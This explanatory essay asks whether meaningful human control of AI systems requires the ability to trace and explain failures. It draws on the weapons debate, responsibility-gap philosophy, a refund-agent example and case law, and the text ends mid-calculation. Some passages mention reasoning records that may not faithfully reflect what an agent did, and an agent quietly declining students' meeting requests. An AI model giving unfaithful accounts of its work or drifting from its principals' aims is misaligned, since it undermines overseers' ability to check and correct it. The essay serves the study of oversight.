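# Does meaningful human control of AI systems require the ability to trace and explain failures?

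## What the question means

Meaningful human control is enough control over a machine for people to remain responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and lawyers, engineers and philosophers now apply it to many other systems, including self-driving cars, diagnostic software and AI agents (AI models that use software tools to take actions over many steps). On most accounts, merely sitting near the machine or having a button to press is not enough. One dispute about what else is needed is whether people must be able to find out why a system failed and who is responsible for the failure, or whether it is enough to restrict what the system can do.

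### Two kinds of control over one agent

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent for customer service and refunds any faulty item within 30 days. On 20 November, a customer asks for a refund on a $40 kettle she bought on 3 November, and the agent wrongly tells her that the refund period is over.

Disputes with customer service chatbots are now common enough to have their own rules. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call the customer back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how courts, regulators and insurers have also begun to make businesses pay for policies their chatbots invented.

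The shop can control its agent without knowing anything about how the agent reaches its answers. It can let the agent read orders but not payroll records, cap each payout at $100, end every conversation after 20 minutes, and require a clerk to approve any refusal of a claim. This is control by limits, in which people restrict a system's inputs, budget, permissions and running time. The choice of limits matters. A cap on payouts protects the shop from excessive payouts but doesn't help the woman with the kettle, because a refusal stays within any spending limit, whereas a clerk reviewing the refusal could catch the error.

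Control by prediction and responsibility requires more knowledge. Under this kind of control, the shop knows in advance how its agent may fail, can find out why it failed, and has someone who answers for the result. Current guidance usually recommends both kinds of control. For example, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, advises firms to give each agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. Under a separate heading, it advises them to "make humans meaningfully accountable" by dividing up duties and auditing the people who approve the agent's actions. A firm that follows all of this advice does not have to ask whether the limits alone would have been enough.

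### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control". The British government had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data as only a small technical step, and held that this could be lawful. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) objected that the promise ruled out very little, because a human always sets some parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". The group called for meaningful human control over each individual attack. Operators would need information, including why the system had proposed a particular object as a target. A human would have to start the attack by a positive action, and the people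 who weighed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for its outcome.

Later that year, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gave diplomats an example of control that fails this standard. A person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, and has no other information, is "in the loop" but has no meaningful control.

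A later paper treats limits as a means of human control. Article 36 (2016) listed predictable, reliable and transparent technology among the elements of control, together with accurate information, timely human judgement and accountability. The group argued that predictability depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. In environments of equal complexity, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for a longer time is less predictable, and so less under control. On this view, limiting area or time is one way to make a weapon more predictable. "Transparent" meant only that practical users should be able to understand how the technology works. The group presented the whole formula as a way to structure negotiations, with "meaningful" marking a threshold that states had yet to define.

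Many states preferred this formula to a ban. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, give three reasons: it left room for some autonomous functions, people without technical training could understand it, and diplomats could use it without defining "autonomy". Researchers then applied it to vehicles, decision-support software, and robots in medicine and care. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted early on that speakers had begun to drop "over individual attacks" from the original phrase, so listeners could no longer tell whether humans were to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. The shop has to resolve the same ambiguity, since it may have firm control over how much its agent pays out in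 a month but very little over any single refusal.

### The responsibility gap

Control matters here because a person can fairly be held responsible only for what she controls, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act on them. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains why this principle gives clear results for ordinary machines. The operating manual specifies how a machine will behave in normal use, so an operator who follows it can predict what the machine will do and takes over both control and responsibility from the manufacturer. For example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

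Machines that learn while they work upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at considerable cost. The manufacturer may have proved that the lift's average waiting time will approach the best possible. But the lift has since changed its own settings, and the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this wait. A responsibility gap is a harm like this one, for which no human can fairly be held responsible because none had the necessary knowledge or control.

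Matthias accepts that no one is to blame for some accidents. When a technician on Earth loses a remotely steered vehicle in a Martian sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society absorbs the loss. He fears that learning machines will make such cases common and increasingly so. He also doesn't think good statistics help. Even if 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance, that figure does not rule out errors, so it does not settle who is responsible for one. This is a difficulty for control by limits, which often gives an estimate of how much can go wrong but not which case will go wrong or why. One could reply that a maker who knowingly sells a fallible lift has accepted its failures in advance. Matthias grants that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats that as separate from responsibility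 for a passenger's half-hour wait for the lift.

His argument depends heavily on learning during operation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, depend on it less. They point out that large bureaucracies produced harms without culprits long before AI, because many people each contributed a little, and that a system that is merely opaque or complicated can do the same. IMDA describes a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints while another agent blocks refunds above a threshold. If different teams set up the two agents, a customer caught between them may have no one to blame, even if neither agent ever learns anything.

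Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also hold that "responsibility" covers four things, which can each be missing without the others. Matthias's gap is a gap in culpability, in which nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain to one another what they did using the system. Public accountability fails when officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, and active responsibility fails when designers and users do not recognise or act on their duty to prevent harm. For example, if a clerk cannot tell a customer why the shop turned her down, the customer still lacks an explanation even if the manager accepts all the blame.

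### Three things that tracing can mean

Writers on AI agents often treat tracing a failure as a single activity. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) groups reconstructing decisions, identifying failure points and assigning responsibility under accountability, and proposes a "decision journal" of inputs, reasoning and actions to support all three. In the kettle example, these are separate tasks.

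*Reconstruction* establishes from records what happened, in what order, and which person or component did it. If the shop stores every conversation, its log shows that the agent opened the order, read the date, opened the refund policy and wrote the refusal. The shop still does not know why the agent treated 17 days as more than 30. It may also have bought the agent from a vendor and put nobody in charge of it. The log may also contain the agent's written reasoning, which is the text a model produces before it answers or acts. IMDA warns that this text may not faithfully explain what an agent did, so it does not settle the cause either.

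To *explain* a failure is to say why it happened and when it would happen again. Now suppose the shop deletes its conversations every night, but an engineer at the vendor discovers that the agent reads dates month first, so it takes an order dated 03/11 to be from 11 March instead of 3 November. She can reproduce the error at will and predict that it won't affect orders placed from the 13th of a month onward. But she can't establish whether the agent turned away the woman with the kettle for this reason, and it is not her job to answer to the people it did turn away.

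Tracing can also mean *finding a human* who understood the system and answers for it. A manager might test the agent on a thousand old claims and see it wrongly refuse about ten of them for reasons no one could discover. She judges this tolerable because customers can appeal, and signs the decision to use it. When the complaint arrives, she answers for it without a log or a diagnosis. She knows nothing of the agent's inner workings, but she understands what it can do and what follows from using it, which is roughly what the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask for in their "tracing condition". Companies seem to care a good deal about this kind of tracing. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a study of how firms oversee agents, reports that one concern among governance professionals was to keep a trace of liability so that every problem has a clear owner.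 Practitioners also reported that it can be hard to keep human oversight over every agent.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a bereaved passenger that a reduced fare could be claimed up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The airline's staff then refused the refund because its policy excluded claims made after travel. The passenger had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but the airline provided no information about what kind of system the chatbot was. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded the passenger $650.88 in damages, although nobody had explained the error or named a person who understood the chatbot. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, but they need separating here because a tribunal can make an organisation pay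 without finding any individual whom it would be fair to blame.

### Which claim is at issue

Tracing is necessary for meaningful control if there is never such control without it, and sufficient if it always brings control about. Something can be necessary without being sufficient. A shop may require a receipt for a refund, for example, and still refuse the refund because the item was bought last year. If limits alone are sufficient for meaningful control, then tracing is not necessary. But showing that tracing is unnecessary would not show that limits are sufficient, because control might need something else, such as a person with enough time to step in.

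The claim that tracing is necessary has several versions, and different evidence bears on each. One version makes tracing part of the definition of meaningful human control. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) defines such control as a unity of understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility. Under this definition, a shop that limits its AI system perfectly but can't trace its failures lacks meaningful control. No experiment can refute this version, because its defenders will deny that a shop without tracing had meaningful control. The dispute is about whether the definition describes something worth caring about.

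Others value tracing as a practical means of dealing with failures. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* recommends records because they let organisations find failure points, correct them and make a repeat less likely. Experiments can test whether tracing has these benefits. The case for tracing as a means weakens if people who receive explanations catch no more errors than people who do not, or if a tighter limit prevents the next wrong refusal as well as tracing does.

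The narrowest version concerns blame only. It allows that the shop may control its agent perfectly well without tracing anything, and adds that nobody can then fairly be at fault for the kettle. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, defend a strong claim of this family, though they also want tracing to help people intervene before harm builds up. By provenance they mean a running record of how much each component, and the party behind it, contributed to an outcome. They measure a party's causal contribution to a harm as

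κ = Pr(harm | what happened) − Pr(harm | the same events without that party's decisions).

If the vendor's date setting raised the chance of a wrong refusal from 0.1 to 0.9, the vendor's κ is 0.8. A party's responsibility is then proportional to its κ, but only for harms it could reasonably have foreseen. Applying the formula doesn't require explaining the agent's inner workings, since investigators could estimate κ by replaying the conversation with the setting changed. Hu and colleagues concede that κ is a theoretical anchor that no one observes directly. Any responsibility left over after the individual shares goes to institutions that could have closed the gap but didn't, so that the shares add up to one. If no institution could have closed it, no one bears the remaining responsibility, and Matthias's gap reopens.

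Each version also needs a scope. Article 36 wanted human control over every individual attack. Few people would ask as much for every $40 refund, and firms already sort their agents' tasks by what is at stake. IMDA reports that Dayos, a software company, grades requests to its IT help desk by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review is realistic. Its agent handles about 60 percent of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of these biweekly. An engineer must approve the agent's proposals for another 30 percent, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. A rule that requires tracing only for serious failures fits this practice, but it assumes that people can recognise a serious failure before tracing it. Refusing one customer a refund for a kettle is a minor failure, but the same misread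 date may have led to refusals for thousands of customers, and the shop might discover them only by investigating the kettle refund.

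## The argument that control requires a human who understands the system

Philosophers who make tracing part of the definition of meaningful human control mostly build on *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, in which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) hold that a system is under such control only if it meets two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. Tracing requires at least one human who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold her responsible for it. Much of the later dispute is about how deep this understanding has to be, and whether anyone can have it when nobody can explain the system's inner workings.

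### Guidance control

The argument starts from a theory of human moral responsibility. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that the kind of control that makes a person morally responsible for an action is what they called guidance control, which has two conditions. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that in a fair range of circumstances a strong reason to act otherwise would change what the person does. The process must also be the person's own.

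An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble in the street may agree that he ought to help, but his phobia keeps him indoors whatever the reasons are, so he lacks guidance control. A brainwashed man may respond well to reasons and still lack guidance control, because the process that moves him is someone else's. People make a process their own by taking responsibility for it. They believe, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those decisions. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter has taken responsibility for that process, because she knows that the coin is random and that she can't blame it for the result.

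Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat a machine through which someone acts as part of the process that leads to her action, drawing on philosophers who hold that human thinking extends into tools and surroundings. If those philosophers are right, we can ask about a weapon and its crew, or a shop and its software, what Fischer and Ravizza asked about a single mind. The theory of extended thinking is contested, but the argument can probably do without it, since the woman with the coin also adopts a process outside her head and is responsible for the result.

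### Tracking and the wolf in the snow

Tracking is the machine version of responding to reasons. To make it precise, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you watch Federer serve for the match in a Wimbledon final, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. In fact rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final. Play resumes later and Federer does win. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know that he had won, because you would have believed it even if he had lost. For a person S to know a proposition p, Nozick held, p must be true, S must believe it, and two conditionals must hold:

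- if p were false, S would not believe p;
- if p were true, S would believe p.

The second conditional matters even when p is already true, because it also covers circumstances slightly different from the actual ones. A system that looks for children near a military target must satisfy both conditionals, reporting children wherever there are any and not reporting them where there are none. It must also track the reasons of the people who use it, so that if children are a reason not to fire, finding them changes what the system does.

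The paper's main example is an image classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures without error. But most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background and the husky photographs did not, and the classifier had learned to look for snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A classifier that had learned to recognise wolves would tell them from huskies against any background. Testing accuracy on more pictures like the original ones would not distinguish the two classifiers. The shop's refund agent has a similar flaw if it reads dates month first. It refuses the November kettle and would refund one bought on 11 March (11/03), yet its record may look good because it reads most dates correctly.

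Anyone who thinks of trying a husky in the snow will find such a flaw without an explanation. An explanation helps mainly by suggesting which test to try. That help matters because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want systems to respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", which requires evidence about unusual cases as well as common ones. They do not expect perfection, and people may set a threshold of reliability for each purpose.

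Limits can also bring a system closer to tracking. On this account, a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians may remain under meaningful human control if planners give it a separate lane where it never meets any. But somebody has to know about this weakness to see that the car needs the lane.

### Tracing and the drunk driver

Tracing is the equivalent for machines of a process being a person's own. Moral philosophers used the word "tracing" long before anyone applied it to AI. A drunk driver may be too impaired at the moment of a crash to respond to any reason, but she is still responsible, because she chose to drink when she knew she would drive. Her responsibility traces back to that choice. If someone had secretly tampered with her brakes, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

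Complex machines add more people to the chain of responsibility. Modern aircraft have collision-avoidance systems that steer them apart in split-second emergencies, and pilots normally defer to these systems. A pilot may override his system in some situations, such as when the other aircraft's pilot has obviously overridden hers. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that a pilot must check beforehand, or have others check for him, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and later finds that the system prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to the skipped check. But no pilot can inspect everything, so he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed to do their part, responsibility may trace to that person. Designers owe pilots a system that they can check without undue difficulty.

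From these cases Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive their condition. At least one human involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must

- (a) understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- (b) understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to her because of those effects and her role.

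Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that there are always people in the chain who are able and motivated to prevent a bad outcome. They reject reading it as a rule for finding a culprit after an accident. The people in the chain therefore need the understanding before the event. The drunk driver knew what drinking could lead to before she started the car, and the pilot had to make his check before take-off.

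Tracing therefore does not by itself require a mechanistic explanation of each failure. People can hold the drunk driver responsible without knowing how alcohol acted on her nerves at that bend, and the woman with the coin can't say why it came up heads. Each understood the kind of risk she was taking. The tampered brakes show that some facts still have to be established afterwards, since people who don't know whether the driver was drunk or the brakes were cut can't say who is responsible for the crash. Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes whether the appropriate person is responsible from whether anyone can know who that is. What someone understood before the event bears on whether they are responsible, but people usually need to reconstruct the event to learn who is.

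### Programmers who know and commanders who answer

In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's cases, the programmers of an autonomous weapon know its limits very well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders know that those decisions are theirs, but they overrate the weapon because they lack training or experience. Although nobody intends to misuse the weapon, it is outside meaningful human control, because no single person both understands its limits and knows that she is responsible for its behaviour. The same would be true of the shop if an engineer at the vendor knew about the misread dates but assumed that the shop checked refusals, while the shop's manager accepted responsibility for refusals but assumed that the agent could read a date.

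Training the commanders would help here, and so might having them talk with the programmers. Examining the machine's inner workings would not, since the programmers already know what they need to know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the case leaves a responsibility gap, but that conclusion is debatable. Somebody sent the commanders out without proper training, and perhaps the commanders, like the careless pilot, should have checked what they were relying on. As with the drunk driver, responsibility could trace back to either failure. But even if an inquiry later found someone to blame, nobody who knew the weapon's limits on the day of the attack thought it was their job to stop it.

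The case also counts against relying on formal rules alone. In his work on NATO's targeting procedures, Roorda had argued that an autonomous weapon can stay under sufficient control without a human operator at the moment of attack if commanders follow the proper procedure when deciding to deploy it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a commander can control an attack from far away and well in advance. But they doubt that a procedure that makes her responsible also makes her understand the weapon or feel that its actions are her own.

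Meaningful human control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, but still uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage, is plainly culpable, yet on this account she has the weapon under control.

### How much understanding is enough

Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the framework doesn't specify what the person in the chain must understand. Knowing how the system typically behaves might be enough, or the person might need expert knowledge of its inner logic. Kozlovski takes the vagueness to be deliberate, because it lets people adapt the condition to different uses.

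The original paper gives some support to each reading. Its derivation of tracing refers to a person who understands and endorses "the mechanism" behind her action, which suggests inner logic. But its fullest account of what a general should know, taken from the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, is almost wholly about behaviour and circumstances and does not include how the software selects a target. The general should consider the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in the particular battlespace, how much supervision the mission may need, whether her staff could switch the weapon off at once, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well the operators are trained.

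Some later writers are stricter. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts both conditions to scientific research and treats tracing as absent when one cannot understand, by the standards of the discipline, how a system's behaviour unfolds. This standard makes sense in science, where understanding is often the purpose of the work. It is less clear why a shop should have to meet it before letting software approve refunds.

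Knowing how a system typically behaves is not enough. Someone who had tested the wolf classifier on a thousand ordinary photographs would have known its typical behaviour and still been wrong about what it could do. But if tracing requires knowledge of a system's inner logic, there may be nobody who can understand a large learned model, however much training they receive. Every such model would then be outside meaningful human control by definition, including one that only sorts mail.

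A standard in between could require the responsible person to know the conditions under which the system has been tested, how often it fails under them, and how much harm it could do under untested conditions. She would have to allow for her ignorance of its inner workings, as the woman who tosses the coin allows for its randomness. Limits on what the system can do make this standard easier to meet. If a manager's refund agent has no access to payroll, she does not have to predict what it would do with payroll records, though she still has to realise that a cap on payouts does not prevent wrongful refusals.

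In Kozlovski's example, the person in charge lacks this knowledge. Herbert, an executive in charge of hiring, rejects a candidate named April because a software system recommended rejecting her. The system is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, and Herbert has good reason to trust it. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination, cannot explain it, and did not express his own values through it. Kozlovski considers giving users access to a system's reasons a common and effective way to achieve tracing in such cases, though tracing involves more than that. Kozlovski also quotes Santoni de Sio, who wrote in 2024 that explainability is "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for addressing responsibility gaps.

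Herbert's case fits that judgement fairly well. Tracing requires one informed human somewhere in the chain, who need not be Herbert. Whoever accredited the system could have found the bias by comparing rejection rates across groups, without explaining any single recommendation. But April may still be owed a reason for her own rejection, and those rates would not give her one.

### One person's understanding and the work of many

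The requirement that one human satisfy both (a) and (b) looks hard to meet when hundreds of people build a system and others run it. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, call this the problem of many hands, and add a "problem of many things", since sensors, processors and several AI systems may all influence one another. They try to turn tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for:

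- The system has an explicit domain of operation, with moral as well as technical boundaries, and stays inside it.
- The people and the AI in it have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and one another's abilities.
- People have the ability and authority they need to act on their responsibility.
- Explicit links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

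For the third property they adopt an ordering from research on human-machine systems:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A manager who has the final say over hiring but just approves the software's ranking has more authority than ability. The driver of a car that mostly drives itself may end up in the same position as her attention, and eventually her skill, fades.

The links in the fourth property run in two directions. Looking forward, anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should be aware of her responsibility at the time. Looking backward, people should be able to readily identify the human decisions that led to any consequence of the system's actions, which calls for logs of decisions about design, use and policy. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that such links may be a stricter requirement than the original tracing condition. In their view,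 tracing fails if the record is missing, even when everyone involved decided responsibly and with full awareness.

That seems too strong as a claim about responsibility, since a drunk driver is responsible even if nobody learns she had been drinking. It is more convincing as a claim about control over time, because an organisation that cannot find the decision behind a harm will struggle to change that decision. But the backward link is a reconstruction of what people decided, and it can exist even when the model's workings remain unexplained. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give explanations of the system's actions a supporting role, saying they can be essential to making people aware of what is at stake. They hold that a system completely lacking any one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but they leave the question of how much of each is enough to an analysis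 of each context.

Whether one person can cover the work of many depends on what she has to know. A pilot who couldn't rebuild his aircraft can still know what its collision-avoidance system will do and when to override it, partly because he has good grounds to trust the people who tell him. Similarly, a commander could be "in a position to understand" a weapon without reading its code if the programmers had to report its limits to the commanders and the commanders could question them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which applies tracking and tracing to crisis teams that work with robot swarms, goes further and requires institutions as well as individuals to control a mission's purpose, operating boundaries, escalation, and review. Institutions can hold knowledge that no individual has. But the case of the programmers and commanders shows the danger of a structure in which everyone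 understands one part and no one feels responsible for the whole.

### Which reasons a system should follow

Tracking has its own difficulties, which affect how much the argument depends on a human who understands the system. Veluwenkamp distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the reasons a person acts on, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an action. A woman who wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one. Many writers on the framework had described tracking in terms of users' intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp objects that a drug addict also acts on motivating reasons, yet lacks control because he cannot respond to the good reasons he has to stop. A theory based on guidance control must therefore concern normative reasons.

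This creates a problem for anyone who also uses tracking to work out who is responsible. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that a normative reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If avoiding a collision is as much the designer's reason as the operator's, a car that brakes in time tracks the reasons of both, so tracking can't single out either as responsible. Veluwenkamp suggests that defenders of the framework could reject such moral theories, return to motivating reasons, or stop using tracking to assign responsibility. He finds the last option most plausible, and it leaves tracing as the only thing that determines who is responsible. If he is right, the argument depends even more on the human who understands the system than it did in the original paper.

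Kozlovski doubts that systems should always follow normative reasons. A gambling addict might tell his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. He has every reason not to go, but it is far from obvious that the car should refuse. Reasons also often don't determine what to do. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better and that they aren't equal either. The same can be true when a hospital must decide which of two patients receives an organ. If a designer gave every reason a numerical weight so that the system could calculate an answer, the precision would be artificial.

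An explanation also achieves less when the reasons don't settle the choice. Suppose the system recommends patient A and cites her age. The doctor knows a reason for choosing A, but she still can't tell patient B why it outweighed the reasons in his favour. Kozlovski allows that such an explanation may be enough to rule out plainly bad reasons, which is much of what people need to assign blame. This limit on explanation applies less to the kettle case, because the shop's 30-day rule settled the matter and the agent got it wrong.

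### Overseeing an agent before it acts

The framework is also harder to apply to AI agents, because they take many small actions too quickly for anyone to approve each one. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. Each meeting the agent declines is easy to justify on its own, but over a week it disproportionately turns down students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice.

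Baum and colleagues want her to exercise control mainly before and after the agent works. She first writes a "normative agenda", which sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter back to her. The agent works within that agenda, supported by technical restrictions on its tools and access. Afterwards she looks for patterns in what it did and revises the agenda. This arrangement includes limits, but someone has to have reasons for choosing them and keep learning from the results. The agenda can also be used to answer Veluwenkamp, because the reasons in it belong to her through her roles. The duty to make time for these students is hers as their supervisor, even if everyone has reason to want students taught well.

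The proposal aims to close what Baum and colleagues call a control gap. The term comes from philosophers who think the search for someone to blame misses the main problem. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because a harm is either nobody's fault or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They see the main problem as machines whose level of risk is morally unacceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define a control gap as a mismatch between the causal control an agent has and the control that morality requires of it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the older concept of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Closing a control gap mostly means making a system safe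 enough before people use it, and explanations matter to that only as far as they help reduce the risk.

Baum and colleagues still hold that the head of the group must answer to a neglected student, even if the head did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. She might justify what happened, offer an excuse or apologise, and she is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse it. She owes the student an answer even if she can't reconstruct which considerations the agent weighed. This separates answerability from technical explanation more sharply than Kozlovski's treatment of Herbert does.

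The proposal still depends heavily on records. Baum and colleagues require the system to keep a human-readable record of the reasoning behind each action, detailed enough for people to compare the agent's conduct with the agenda. They would postpone high-risk deployments if developers cannot meet this and the other technical requirements, and they think current agents generally fall short. Their account of responsibility covers only a single human in charge, so it would need further work to cover a company such as the shop, or several agents that negotiate with one another.

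Their division of responsibility shows why the records matter. The head of the group is at fault if she carelessly left supervision out of the agenda, and the provider is responsible if she included it and the agent ignored it. A copy of the agenda and a log of the week's refusals will often be enough to tell which happened. They may not be enough if the agenda mentioned supervision in general terms and the agent gave it too little weight, because either her wording or the agent's handling of it could explain the refusals.

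## Arguments that control and accountability can do without explanation

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want someone to understand what a system can do, which is a weaker requirement than being able to explain each thing it does. Many published principles for AI require more. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, holds that when an AI system causes harm, people should be able to find out why. Critics of such principles argue that people can control a system and answer for it without explanations if they choose its tasks well, test it thoroughly or follow fixed procedures. Each of these arguments has some merit but usually establishes less than its defenders want.

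### Which decisions need an explanation

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) takes the purpose of these principles to be control. A loan officer who knows why software rejected an applicant can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the rejection. Robbins claims only that the principles assume this account of meaningful human control, not that it is the best one.

He uses "explanation" to mean the considerations that counted for or against a decision. Neither a description of the machinery nor a good track record supplies these. If a nurse asks why the best heart surgeon in the world left a sponge inside a patient, saying that the surgeon is the best in the world does not answer the question. Even a true explanation may fail to justify a decision. A chess player might find the best move only because he likes the pieces to look balanced, and nobody should ask him for advice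 on the next move. Similarly, the misread date explains why the shop's agent refused to refund the kettle but does not justify the refusal.

Robbins's case against requiring all AI to be explainable has four premises:

1. People owe explanations for decisions that could harm someone, whatever process produced the decision.
2. Many uses of AI carry little risk of harm, so nobody owes an explanation for them.
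3. Where someone does owe an explanation, it helps only if a human can tell acceptable considerations from unacceptable ones.
4. A human who can do that could write the acceptable considerations into an ordinary program, and would not need machine learning.

He concludes that the requirement would block harmless uses of machine learning and make the other uses pointless. When his daughter hits her brother, he demands to know why, but he accepts a shrug when she suddenly starts dancing. It would be odd to require children to be explainable in general. Similarly, when a bank's software flags a card payment as fraudulent, the customer can say whether she made it, so the bank mainly needs to know whether the software catches fraud better than the alternatives.

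This advice suits the shop well, because checking whether 17 days is less than 30 doesn't require a learned model. The agent could talk to customers and leave the date check to a few lines of ordinary code, which would have given the woman her refund.

The fourth premise is the weakest. A loan officer who sees at once that an applicant's height is irrelevant may still be unable to list every relevant factor and say how much each should count. A learned model might weigh the evidence better than any rule she could write, and she could still catch it using height. Robbins considers a diagnostic system that relies on a patient's eye colour, which doctors would not recognise as either a good or a bad reason. They could test whether eye colour indicates the disease and, if it did, add it to an ordinary program. That works for one clear factor but is less promising for a model that combines thousands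 of them.

His examples also show how hard it is to recognise a harmless use. Software that listens to emergency calls detected cardiac arrests with 93 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins says it cannot cause harm, because without it the operator would have missed the same cases. But he mentions a worry that operators may come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software reports one, and so miss cases they used to catch. He also considers software that classifies moles as malignant or benign, and says a malignant result simply leads to a biopsy. Yet a wrong "benign" could send a patient home with cancer, and he reports that the software does worse on dark skin. He is right that doctors can discover this difference by comparing error rates.

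Whether people need an explanation depends on the decision and on whether they have another way to check the result. Accountability may still require explanations for decisions that call for reasons, such as refusing a loan or sentencing a criminal. Robbins would keep opaque systems away from those decisions and have people or readable programs make them.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

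A more ambitious argument, drawn from medicine, also covers high-stakes decisions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have long used lithium to stabilise patients' moods although its mechanism remains uncertain. They were right to use both drugs because experience and trials showed that they helped. If a diagnostic system does equally well in equally careful tests, not knowing how it works should not stop doctors from using it either.

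Plausible explanations have also hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed they were wrong. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. Researchers tested beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped the trial early because those who took the supplements developed more cancer and died more often. When doctors can't have both a good explanation and a good trial, they should choose the trial.

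On this view, regulators should treat an AI system somewhat like a drug. They should approve it only for tasks where tests have shown it to be accurate, compare it with existing care, and keep checking it after hospitals adopt it.

A prediction model for pneumonia shows both the appeal and the difficulty of this view. The model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger. The researchers therefore preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct. Defenders of testing reply that the ratings were accurate for patients who got the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use them for a decision nobody had tested them on. That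 seems right, but somebody still had to realise that predicting who will survive with the usual care is different from deciding who can safely go home. A trial of the model in its new role might also have revealed the problem, though perhaps only after patients were harmed.

The strength of a test can be put in numbers. Suppose the shop tries its agent on 300 claims, chosen at random from those it normally receives, and finds no wrong refusals. An agent that wrongly refused 1 percent of claims would pass this test with probability

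0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

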